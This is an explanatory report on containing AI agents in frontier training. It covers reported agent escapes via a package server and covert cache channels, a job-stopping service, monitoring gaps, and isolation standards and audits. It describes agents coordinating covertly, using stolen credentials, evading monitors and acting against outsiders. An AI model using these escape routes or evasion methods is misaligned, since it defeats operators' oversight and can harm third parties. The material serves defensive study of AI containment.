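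Most of these channels were slow and hard to exploit, and in most of the tests OpenAI had told the agents which channel to use or given them a protocol. Both agents also have to cooperate. If they had never been in contact, they would need to arrive independently at the same code for their messages, although copies of one model might do this more easily than unrelated agents. However, Tom's Hardware cites a 2017 demonstration in which a cache channel between two of Amazon's cloud machines was fast enough to carry a remote login session.

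OpenAI responded by adding checks for models trying to coordinate. These may catch an agent that writes suspicious timing code or discusses the plan in its reasoning, but they leave the channel in place. Giving each task its own processor would remove the channel, but some hardware would sit idle.

### The repairs

Before it resumed training on 1 October, OpenAI closed the gap that the September agent had used. It added the two layers of blocking and restricted name lookups to approved domains and record types. It also reviewed its monitoring and the mechanism that should have stopped the run automatically. OpenAI says it responded to the flaws that the red team found by installing patches, tightening network restrictions and telling the vendors. It also says it strengthened the environment before restarting, but public records give dates for only a few of the individual repairs.

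One of those records concerns a flaw whose fix went unreleased for months. During the campaign, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a compression library used by a lot of web software, that could let an attacker run code by sending malicious compressed data. Diario TI reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a vulnerability, but had not released a new version. The corrected versions came out on 21 October, almost three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, though OpenAI could have repaired its own copies earlier. On 22 October, researchers at the security company Imperva said they had used the flaw to run code on an unpatched version of Node.js, a popular system for running JavaScript.

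Another repair, to Kata Containers, is less closely connected to the campaign. Kata runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines, and its security notice from February describes a flaw that gives an attacker full control inside the virtual machine but, as far as anyone knows, no access to the host. The notice is evidence that OpenAI's hardening work began long before September, but not that an agent escaped from Kata. According to DIGIT, OpenAI also worked with the maintainers of gVisor and of Moby, the project behind Docker.

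### The limits of the red-team test

The agents had advantages that a model in training should not have, so the campaign's results probably overstate how easily such a model would find the same flaws. But the campaign cannot rule out other flaws. The agents found fewer vulnerabilities as it went on, perhaps because few were left, or perhaps because these models had already found most of the ones they could. OpenAI expects future models to discover flaws that nobody knows about today.

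Operators can estimate the remainder by having two teams search separately. Suppose the first team finds 30 flaws and the second finds 20, with 12 in common. The second team found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, there are about 50:

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{30 \times 20}{12} = 50$$

Together the teams found 38 flaws, which leaves an estimated 12 or so undiscovered. The estimate assumes that the teams find flaws independently. Teams of agents running the same model will tend to find the same flaws, which makes the number remaining look smaller than it is. A team that uses a different model, or a team of experienced human testers, would give a better estimate.

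Testing on a copy of the training environment misses mistakes that people later make in the real one. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote on X in September that thousands of researchers build, modify and test these environments. The September escape resulted from a wrong setting. OpenAI has now adopted continuous red-teaming, but this helps catch such mistakes only if the company keeps its copies up to date.

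### Control Room

OpenAI has also built a central service for stopping research jobs, called Control Room. It works by cutting off a job's access to the model. The technology outlet CIOL describes the process:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training run or an evaluation. The job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier. A job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case.
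2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends its identifier to an inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has authorisation, and only then generates the output.
4. A researcher or a monitoring system can order Control Room to stop the job. The engines then refuse its requests.
5. If an engine cannot get authorisation because Control Room has failed or somebody has interfered with it, the engine also refuses.

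A stop order can take up to 35 seconds to work because the system stores recent authorisations to handle the number of requests. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero, according to a statement quoted by The Insider.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because its research jobs are numerous, change often and may contain bugs, but obtain model output through relatively few routes. This placement also helps against self-modification, because an agent that rewrites its own job's code cannot remove a check that runs elsewhere. To avoid the check, the agent would need an engine that doesn't check for authorisation, and OpenAI says it continuously searches for such engines. Control Room would have no control over weights that had already left the company.

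Cutting off the model does not stop programs that the agent has already started. A job's ordinary code can keep running after Control Room revokes the job's authorisation, and a script that an agent left on somebody else's server could too. Operators still need to shut down the sandbox, block its network traffic and revoke its credentials.

The 35 seconds also exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. In August, OpenAI set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. The table compares these limits with the September incident.

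| Step | What happened on 20 September | Longest time under the August targets, with Control Room |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 12 minutes after the request | 30 minutes |
| Human response | Acknowledged 3 minutes later | 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm |
| Stopping the job | About two and a half hours | 35 seconds |

Sources count the two and a half hours from slightly different moments, at most 15 minutes apart. If the reviewer had ordered a stop on seeing the alert, Control Room should have ended the run about 16 minutes after the request. Under the August targets, a serious case could still last an hour, and the 35 seconds would account for about 1% of it. Speeding up decisions therefore matters much more than eliminating that delay. Letting the monitor stop a job itself, which Control Room permits, would help, but each false alarm would then interrupt legitimate research.

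Activity that no monitor detects can continue indefinitely. CIOL points out that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room, and no figures for how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

Refusing requests during a failure is safer, but it stops every job that depends on the service, so researchers may press for exceptions. An exception that lets jobs continue without authorisation would be most dangerous when an agent had caused the failure.

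### Safety cases for training

Control Room's first step relies on an approved safety case. Safety-critical industries have long used such cases to argue that a system is safe enough to deploy, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). OpenAI applies the idea earlier, to a model still in training, whose behaviour may change during the run the safety case covers.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September escape, says companies should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigating incidents in which models misbehaved. The document calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power,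 because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. A job can therefore have an "approved safety case" in Control Room without the kind of argument an aviation regulator would expect.

OpenAI has since made large-scale red-teaming part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training and evaluation may proceed. This should help with assumptions like the one that failed in September, when OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, because agents will have tried to disprove them. Approval remains internal. In November, OpenAI said that its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

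The same November document says that the Hugging Face incident showed why sandboxing alone is not enough for highly capable models. OpenAI relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment. As a model gains wider access in deployment, the company relies more on alignment and on other controls around the model.

### Anthropic's approach

Anthropic's May 2026 article on containment is about its products, so it applies only partly to frontier training. Those products use finished models, and the things at risk include the customer's files.

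Anthropic uses a different barrier for each product. The throwaway containers on claude.ai run under gVisor on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code uses the sandbox features of the customer's own operating system. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine with six main isolation mechanisms, two of which operate outside the machine's kernel and would still work if the agent took over the kernel. Operators can also restrict what the agent does to the files it needs, for example by letting it edit files in a folder but not delete them. This limits the damage an agent can do inside its boundary, which a stronger barrier would not do.

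Anthropic found that its hypervisors, gVisor and system-call filters had been dependable and that the parts it had built itself were the weakest, including the proxy that let an attacker's file upload through. The company fixed this flaw by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only that machine's own session token. The new proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. OpenAI's agents found the same kind of weakness in the authentication service.

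Other failures came from performing steps in the wrong order. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading the project's settings.

OpenAI's campaign supports Anthropic's suspicion of services close to the boundary, but not its confidence in standard isolation software. This may be because Anthropic reported what had failed in use and in its own exercises, while OpenAI put enormous effort into testing the standard components and sent fixes to the developers of gVisor, among others. Anthropic's judgement was reasonable in May, but operators should not rely on it for models as capable as those OpenAI used.

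Anthropic has also begun to restrict its newest models' access to the live internet. It did so two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, or around 9 October, according to TechCrunch reporting summarised in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*. Close competitors took similar steps within weeks of each other, which bears on an objection from Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher. He had doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that was alone in cutting off its data centres.

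### What isolation costs

A stored web is less realistic than the live one. Pages are missing, nothing changes in response to events, and no real person answers a message. The models still have to work on the live web after release, because many of them power agents that browse and use applications for customers. Unless graders penalise reckless actions as if the websites were real, a model could also learn that such actions have no consequences, because offline they harm no outsider.

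Isolation also makes evaluations of dangerous abilities less realistic, so a low score from an offline test is not strong evidence of safety. Britain's AI Security Institute had given its agents internet access in cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk tests after some agents acted against real systems, and tightened internet access before resuming.

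Isolation has also delayed research. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and kept its largest planned run on hold. Many jobs involving Astra, its next flagship model, stayed paused until engineers moved them to the new environment. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. The September pause lasted another 11 days.

The company says that meeting the new standards took substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays". One of the few costs it has quantified is monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing as generating the output it checks. The red-team campaign and the upkeep of the stored web add to the expense. The anonymous engineer nevertheless describes sandboxing as a tractable problem, and the restart suggests that a large laboratory can afford it.

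### What outsiders have checked

Almost everything known about OpenAI's offline environment comes from OpenAI, including the results of the red-team campaign and Control Room's 35-second limit. Diario TI notes that the October publication is not an independent audit. Public vulnerability notices confirm some flaws and repairs, but they cannot show that the whole arrangement works.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to study how the company monitored its internal agents, a safeguard related to isolation. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* adds that two settings could switch off monitoring for new agents. The researchers estimated that only 75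 to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running GPT-5.5 or a model at least as powerful qualified for monitoring.

These findings describe the system on or before 21 July. OpenAI has since expanded it, and said in November that it monitored all internal deployments that use tools. OpenAI also says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. The findings still matter for the red-team result, because OpenAI's claim that agents found no easy and hidden route to the internet depends on how reliable its monitors are.

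The terms of the review limit what the public can learn from it. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. Both groups said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

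To review containment itself, assessors would have to test the real training environment as well as a copy, and choose their own models and methods. They could also trigger a harmless breach without warning the staff on duty and time every step until the last process stopped. This would measure the interval that caused the trouble in September, which cannot be measured by testing Control Room alone.

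## What do technical standards require of isolation?

An outside assessor needs a written requirement against which to judge a laboratory's isolation. Several bodies have published requirements or advice that could serve, but most of these documents were designed for ordinary software or to stop outside attackers, and few cover an agent that starts inside the boundary.

### Who has to follow what

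A standard, in the strict sense, is a list of requirements that a recognised body has agreed and worded so that someone can check whether they are met, a process called conformity assessment. Companies can usually choose whether to follow a standard, though their customers may insist on a certificate. A voluntary guideline gives advice, often in general terms, and a company policy is a promise that the company can change. A regulator or court can penalise a company only for ignoring a legal duty, which comes from legislation or a contract.

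Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July, which shows how quickly a policy can change. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition that publishes guidance on AI security, notes that the accompanying roadmap includes allowlists for outgoing traffic among its security goals. Such a goal describes what Anthropic intends to build, so an assessor would need other evidence of what is already in place.

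A document's status also depends on who adopts it. Federal agencies have to apply SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CNSS (2022), the committee that sets security rules for US military and intelligence systems, adopts a modified version for those systems. A private AI laboratory does not have to apply the catalogue unless it signs a contract that requires this. Agencies can also write the stricter requirements in NIST's *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting CUI* into contracts with companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. A laboratory's own model weights would not normally count as such information.

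Courts can also give a voluntary document some force. If someone sues a company over an agent's actions, a judge may use published advice to assess whether the company took reasonable care.

### Boundaries and information flows

Four controls in SP 800-53 deal directly with isolation. NIST published the fifth revision of the catalogue in 2020 and has amended it since.

| Control | What it requires | What it could mean for the coding agent |
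|---|---|---|
| Boundary protection (SC-7) | Monitor and control traffic at the outer boundary and at key points inside it, and connect to outside networks only through managed interfaces | A monitored gateway between the sandbox and the package proxy |
| Information flow enforcement (AC-4) | Enforce the organisation's rules about where information may go | Only reviewed patches can move from the workspace to the training code |
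| Process isolation (SC-39) | Keep a separate execution domain for each running process | One run's programs cannot read another's memory |
| Covert channel analysis (SC-31) | Look for covert storage or timing channels and estimate the most they could carry | An estimate for the cache that two sandboxes share |

Each control has optional enhancements, several of which match barriers that AI laboratories have had to learn about from experience. The enhancements for boundary protection include refusing all traffic by default, failing safely when a firewall breaks down, and regularly testing whether data can get out. Information flow enforcement has an enhancement for one-way hardware, which in practice means a data diode.

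An organisation starts from one of three baseline sets of controls, depending on whether a breach of the system would have a low, moderate or high impact. All three include boundary protection and process isolation. The moderate and high baselines add information flow enforcement and refusing traffic by default. None includes covert channel analysis, so an organisation has to decide for itself whether to add it.

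Many controls also contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as which flows to forbid or how often to test, so an assessor has to read those entries to know how strong the isolation is. The process isolation control requires very little, since any modern operating system already gives each process its own memory. An ordinary Linux computer running an agent with no sandbox could satisfy it.

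### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial control systems, gives more guidance on how to divide a network. It originated in factories and power plants, where a compromised office computer must not be able to operate the machinery. Engineers group equipment with the same security needs into zones. Every communication path between zones belongs to a conduit, which has its own security requirements.

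For the coding agent, the sandbox, package proxy, build server and training cluster could each be a zone. Drawing the conduits between them would show the chain from the sandbox to the training cluster, which a firewall rule at the sandbox does not show. The engineers would then have to give each conduit a purpose and a level of protection, or remove it.

Each zone and conduit also gets a target security level from 1 to 4, depending on the attacker it has to withstand. Level 1 covers accidental or casual violations. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks by people with simple methods, few resources and general skills. Level 3 covers sophisticated attacks by people with moderate resources and specialist knowledge of control systems. Level 4 covers attackers with the same methods and knowledge, but with extensive resources and strong motivation.

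Part 3-3 of the series, from 2013, sets stricter isolation requirements at higher levels. Level 1 requires logical separation between control networks and other networks. Level 2 adds physical separation and requires traffic to be refused by default. From level 3, a zone must be able to enter "island mode", in which it cuts all communication across its boundary and keeps working. Level 4 requires the most critical control networks to be logically and physically isolated from the rest.

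Island mode would let staff at an AI laboratory cut off a suspect training cluster without losing the run, but only if nothing inside the cluster depends on an outside service. OpenAI's training environment still had outside connections for logging and authentication in October, so cutting all of them might have stopped training.

IEC 62443 is voluntary unless a law, regulator or customer requires it, and it does not mention AI agents. A laboratory could still use the standard's method without claiming to conform.

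### A numerical limit on leakage

Modern standards rarely give a figure for how much information may leak. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, gave one in the 1980s (first edition 1983, final edition 1985). It was for computers that held secrets at several levels of classification and had users who were not cleared to see all of them.

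The Orange Book classed a covert channel as "high" bandwidth if it carried more than 100 bits a second, roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time, on the grounds that a system that could leak data that fast could hardly be called "secure". Channels below 1 bit a second were acceptable in most settings, because they were often built deep into a system's design and removing them could be very expensive. Where possible, the system was also supposed to let administrators audit the use of any channel that could exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

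| Rate in the Orange Book | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak a terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits a second ("high" above this) | 2.6 seconds | 2,500 years |
| 1 bit a second (acceptable below this) | 4.3 minutes | 250,000 years |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds (auditable above this) | 43 minutes | 2.5 million years |

By these figures, the shared cache's leak of about 27 bits a second falls between "high" and acceptable. Lengthening each turn to one second reduced the leak to 0.27 bits a second, which would have been acceptable under the Orange Book in most settings, with auditing.

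The limits suited documents better than keys. At 1 bit a second, a page of 2,000 characters takes nearly four and a half hours to leak, but an encryption key takes only a few minutes and may unlock everything else. The limits also applied to each channel separately, so a hundred channels that each carried just under 1 bit a second would all pass, even though together they would leak almost 100 bits a second.

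The Orange Book required designers to search for covert storage channels only in its higher classes, and for timing channels only in the top two. The Pentagon cancelled it in 2002, after the international Common Criteria had replaced it for evaluating products. Both the Common Criteria and SP 800-53 let the organisation set the maximum rate at which covert channels may leak data, with no universal limit. An AI laboratory would therefore have to work out its own limit from the smallest secret it needs to protect.

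### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which has become the usual reference for how well a laboratory protects its models. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a laboratory at each level could probably stop. The examples of attackers in the table are RAND's.

| Level | Attacks it should withstand | Example of the attacker's resources |
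|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
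| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

These levels are unrelated to those in IEC 62443, although both use the abbreviation SL. A supplier that advertises an industrial firewall as "SL3" is not claiming that it can stop crime syndicates from stealing a model.

Isolation requirements are much stricter at SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable attackers. RAND thought a laboratory would need completely isolated networks for training and research, physical limits on how fast data can leave any network that holds the weights, and new hardware that runs a model for its users without revealing the weights. RAND did not think laboratories could reach SL5 soon, or without government help. The SL5 Task Force has since been working out what a laboratory would have to build, and published its first recommendations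 in late 2025.

The levels are research advice with no certificate or legal force, and they cover only part of containment. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, a column by the chief executive of the software company Coder, points out that they rate how well a laboratory resists the theft of weights, not whether a particular agent's sandbox will contain it. A laboratory with excellent protection for its weights could still let an agent post to an outside party's wiki.

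RAND's measures of attackers are also hard to apply to an agent. CoSAI recommends treating an agent as an insider threat, because it can read secrets, write code and use both, whatever its intentions. RAND puts insiders at SL3, alongside groups of ten people working for several months. But the agent in the Trail of Bits test escaped a virtual machine in hours, and OpenAI's evaluation in July had tens of thousands of agents. Measuring attackers by months of human work and dollars probably understates what a group that large can attempt in a weekend.

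### Requirements written for AI

NIST is adapting SP 800-53 for AI through "overlays", which select the controls relevant to one kind of system and add instructions for applying them. In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline of an overview and of an overlay for predictive AI, meaning systems that classify things or make forecasts. NIST had earlier proposed overlays for single agents, groups of agents and AI developers, which would be more relevant to containment. NIST asked for comments on the January outline, which imposed no requirements.

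The European standards body ETSI goes further in EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The voluntary standard, published around the start of 2026 and developed from a 2025 specification, requires developers to create dedicated environments for developing and tuning models. They must enforce the separation with technical controls and least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access it needs. An AI system that works with other systems should get only the permissions its function requires. The standard doesn't specify how strong the separation must be, so either a container or an air gap could qualify.

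ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and independent auditors can certify companies against it. It requires a company to assess its risks, choose controls, and record which of the standard's listed controls it uses and why it leaves out the others. None of the listed controls requires a sandbox, a closed network or any other specific barrier. If the company decides from its own assessment to isolate a system, an auditor can ask whether it did so.

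Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. Following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, is one way to demonstrate compliance. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still applies to the company.

The code's safety and security chapter is unusual in addressing the risk that a model copies out its own weights. To reduce this risk, its measures against insiders include sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines and isolated code execution. A company may use a different measure if it achieves the same aim. Like the ETSI standard, the code sets no test for the strength of the sandbox.

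Mickens and colleagues propose a much more specific law. Their Guillotine design includes a "policy hypervisor", a set of regulations that would formally specify how to build a Guillotine machine and require potentially dangerous models to run on one. A regulator would sign the machines' certificates, and hardware inspections would be compulsory. This would give assessors something definite to check, but the law would require a design that nobody has built.

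CoSAI's guidance is closer to what engineers can do now. It advises operators to treat every permitted connection as a possible leak, including the connection to the model. Before each run, software should check that the sandbox blocks what it is supposed to block. Blocked attempts should raise an alarm, because operators have no reason to investigate attempts they don't know about. CoSAI also asks operators to set a deadline for patching the software that isolates the agent, measure whether they meet it, and leave no known exploitable flaws in that software.

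Even so, CoSAI accepts that isolation has limits. In one case it describes, a consumer agent built on Claude cancelled a stranger's gym reservation through a booking service it had permission to use. The service did not check whose reservation it was. CoSAI proposes limiting the permission itself, so that an agent may change only its own user's booking.

### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, advice aimed at the failures of that summer. The agencies were NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, which is responsible for defending civilian networks. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*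 explains that the title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order told federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The term does not mean that the agents are smarter than people.

The agencies define a control incident as AI agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's limits on the task or the operator's means of human oversight. The limits can be explicit or implied, and the incident need not affect anyone outside the company. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

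This differs from the usual definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, because in a control incident the AI system is the source. The July attack on Hugging Face was both kinds of incident. An agent could cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving a machine when it should not. It could also do so by exploiting a setting that a person had got wrong, so a company cannot exclude a case like the misconfigured tests at Anthropic by blaming human error.

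"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to act. The agencies regard actions caused by prompt injection, or by a trigger hidden in the model, as instructed, and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. The incident in which a malicious file made Cowork upload a user's files would therefore fall outside the definition, although the same barrier failed.

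TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls this exclusion a blind spot. Responders often won't know at first whether an agent departed from its task by itself or obeyed an attacker, and they have to close the connection either way. The exclusion still has some justification, because an agent that went wrong by itself may need different training, while one that obeyed an attacker may need better filtering. Attacks that take over an agent can also be counted as ordinary cybersecurity incidents.

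The agencies' first practice covers technical controls and contains most of their advice on isolation. Operators should give agents only the access they need, restrict their network traffic to a strict allowlist where possible, and send any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. They should also discard infrastructure after one use where possible, and limit communication between agents to the intended channels. The package server that OpenAI's agents used as a message board would not have met either of these last two recommendations.

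Operators should also map where an agent could leave something that persists after its run ends. The agencies single out any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model without monitoring. These are probably the most serious channels for a self-improving system, since a copy running elsewhere could continue the work with no operator.

The agencies tell operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Under this assumption, operators can't leave a wrong setting until the next review, and they have to work out what else would stop an agent that found it. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop in May had similarly warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use many tools and connected services.

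The first practice also covers instructions and testing. Agents should receive clear instructions on the task's scope and limits, which help an honest agent but are a weak barrier by themselves. Both people and AI systems should attack the controls before anyone relies on them, but AI systems should do so only where they could not harm critical systems if they strayed outside the test. OpenAI's use of isolated copies of its own network seems to meet this condition.

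**Monitoring and restarting.** The later practices tell operators to monitor the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, and to keep agents away from the monitors and logs, according to a summary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green in National Law Review. Operators can also plant "canaries", such as a fake password that no agent should find, so that any use of it reveals an escape. The Mitiga co-founder objects that these four layers omit accounts and access tokens. His company sells security services, but the criticism is fair because OpenAI's agents used stolen and forged credentials in July. The practices do tell operators to revoke any credentials that an agent has accessed.

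*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies also caution against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. But Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that laboratories rely almost entirely on AI monitors because there is too much data for people to read.

Before restarting agents after an incident, operators should rebuild from verified copies and confirm that the monitors, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk before a run starts or resumes. One suggested test is to replay the agent's recorded actions against the strengthened controls. This would catch a failed repair, but it covers only the route the agent took last time. OpenAI's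 repairs in early July might have passed this test, because the agents got out on 8 July through a different flaw.

The practices also include "training-safe recovery" from incidents that happen during training, which means that the recovery should not reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident or make similar behaviour harder to detect later. A laboratory that fixed the sandbox but kept rewarding the recorded attempts would not be following this practice, even if no agent ever used the same route again. Ordinary software does not learn from a security breach, so few of the older standards have an equivalent.

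The practices are voluntary, and National Law Review notes that they are expressly not legal or compliance guidance. It still predicts that they will become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and that the definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. Existing legal duties to report incidents still apply, and the agencies also invite companies to share details of control incidents and near-misses.

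MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. The agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions.

### Scoring a sandbox

None of these documents gives an operator a simple way to compare two sandboxes. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026, is an attempt to do so. It is a community draft still under review, and no standards body has adopted it. TechRadar's column on sandboxes describes how it divides containment into seven layers:

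| Layer | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | What separates the agent's programs from the host? |
| 2. Resource limits | Can the agent use up the processor, memory, disk or time? |
| 3. Filesystem boundary | What can it read, write or delete? |
| 4. Network boundary | What can it communicate with? |
| 5. Credentials and secrets | Can it see, use or leak them? |
| 6. Action governance | Can it do something destructive or unauthorised? |
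| 7. Observability and audit | Can people see what it did, when and why? |

Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means that nothing enforces the limit, and 1 means that the limit works only if the agent's program complies with it. At 2, software outside the program enforces the limit, but an operator could change the settings. At 3, the operating-system kernel enforces it and the program cannot undo it. At 4, the limit is structural, meaning that the thing to be protected does not exist inside the sandbox, for example because the machine has no network device. A separate score from 0 to 3 measures how finely operators can adjust the controls.

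Fixed rules then determine whether a sandbox addresses a given threat. For data theft, the filesystem, network and credential layers must each score at least 2. Suppose the coding agent's sandbox scores 3 for files and 2 for the network, but only 1 for credentials because the agent can read a password stored on the machine. The sandbox fails because of its credential score. If the operators move the password to a proxy outside the sandbox, and the proxy adds it to approved requests, the credential score rises to 4 and the sandbox passes.

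Operators can combine products and count the best score at each layer. This is a convenient way to find gaps, but it assumes that the products work together and that the stronger one covers every route. The scores also describe how a barrier works, not how hard it is to break. Small virtual machines get the top score for compute isolation, but OpenAI's agents have escaped from virtual machines of that type.

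The column uses only public disclosures to score the environment from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July. It gives the network boundary a 2 and credentials a 0 or 1. Action governance also gets a 0 or 1, because OpenAI had removed the model's safeguards for the test. Several other layers have no score because OpenAI had not described them. The single network score doesn't show that the block on direct connections held while the package server let the agents out.

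He pointed out that the taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as shutting down the agent or replacing stolen credentials, and that it scores whether logs exist and resist tampering but not how quickly a warning reaches a person. A useful score would also have to include the time until someone stops the agent, which was the longer delay in the September escape.

The project has scored 26 products, mostly from their documentation, and identifies which scores nobody has verified. It also provides a program that operators can run inside a sandbox to test the claims.

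## Why can a system that meets the standards still fail to contain?

An auditor inspecting OpenAI's research network in early July 2026 would probably have passed most of it, yet agents reached the internet through the package server. Nearly every step of that route had controls of the kind that SP 800-53 and similar documents require.

### An audit of the route out

Nobody has published an audit of this environment. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings about the incident, but does not describe their work as an assessment against a standard. The verdicts in the table are therefore judgements about what an auditor would have found, based on OpenAI's own account.

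| Step on the route | Relevant control | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet | Boundary: refuse outgoing traffic by default | Pass |
| The sandboxes could contact a package server that did have one | Boundary: reach outside networks only through managed interfaces | Probably pass |
| Until early July, many runs shared one login for the server | Credentials: give each user only the access it needs | Probably fail |
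| Agents exploited a flaw that the server's maker did not know about | Patching: install fixes within a deadline | Pass |
| The server fetched web pages that had nothing to do with packages | Boundary: enforce the organisation's rules on where information may go | Unable to tell |
| A tool detected a scan on 27 June, and staff let the run continue | Monitoring: detect and investigate suspicious activity | Probably pass |
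| Agents used the internet from 8 July, and OpenAI noticed something wrong on 19 July | Monitoring: watch traffic at the outer boundary | Unable to tell |

The package server would probably have passed because it was a managed interface in the ordinary sense, a single internal machine that OpenAI ran. An assessor using IEC 62443 might have been more suspicious because the server's link to the internet would count as a separate conduit.

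Whether the server passes on information flow depends on rules that OpenAI has not published. If the rules allowed the server to contact only package registries, an auditor should have failed it, because agents could make it contact other addresses. If the rules covered only the sandboxes, the server did not break them.

An auditor reviewing the scan on 27 June would have found what an incident procedure is supposed to produce: an alert, an investigation that identified the right evaluation, and a decision by the staff on call. The decision was wrong, but few auditors could have known that at the time. The 11 days of undetected internet use are harder to judge. OpenAI could later date the first successful outside request to the minute, so some record existed, but an auditor would also need to know whether anyone was responsible for reading such records.

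The shared login was the clearest failure on the agents' route to the internet, and OpenAI had removed it from new runs by 6 July. That day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. An audit that afternoon would have found the main fault corrected and the repair apparently working, but agents were on the internet about 35 hours after the first failed attempt.

OpenAI also failed to patch a known flaw in a Linux kernel, but the agents did not use that flaw to get online. On 19 July, they adapted a published attack on it to take over a machine that ran the package server. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticises OpenAI in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) for rebuilding the server without fixing the flaw, which had been public for weeks. An auditor would have been right to object. But the agents had already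 been online for 11 days, so patching the kernel would have protected OpenAI's other internal systems without closing the agents' route to the internet.

### Where compliance falls short

Many security standards assume the attacker starts outside the system. Even NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which is specifically about AI agents, treats prompt injection as the primary threat. Its mandatory controls restrict network traffic and block the agent from writing to configuration files or outside its workspace. Virtualisation and keeping secrets away from the agent are only recommendations. This ranking is reasonable against an outsider who slips an instruction into a file, but less suitable for an agent that has hours to explore and starts with a working login, which was all OpenAI's agents needed to create their first message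 board.

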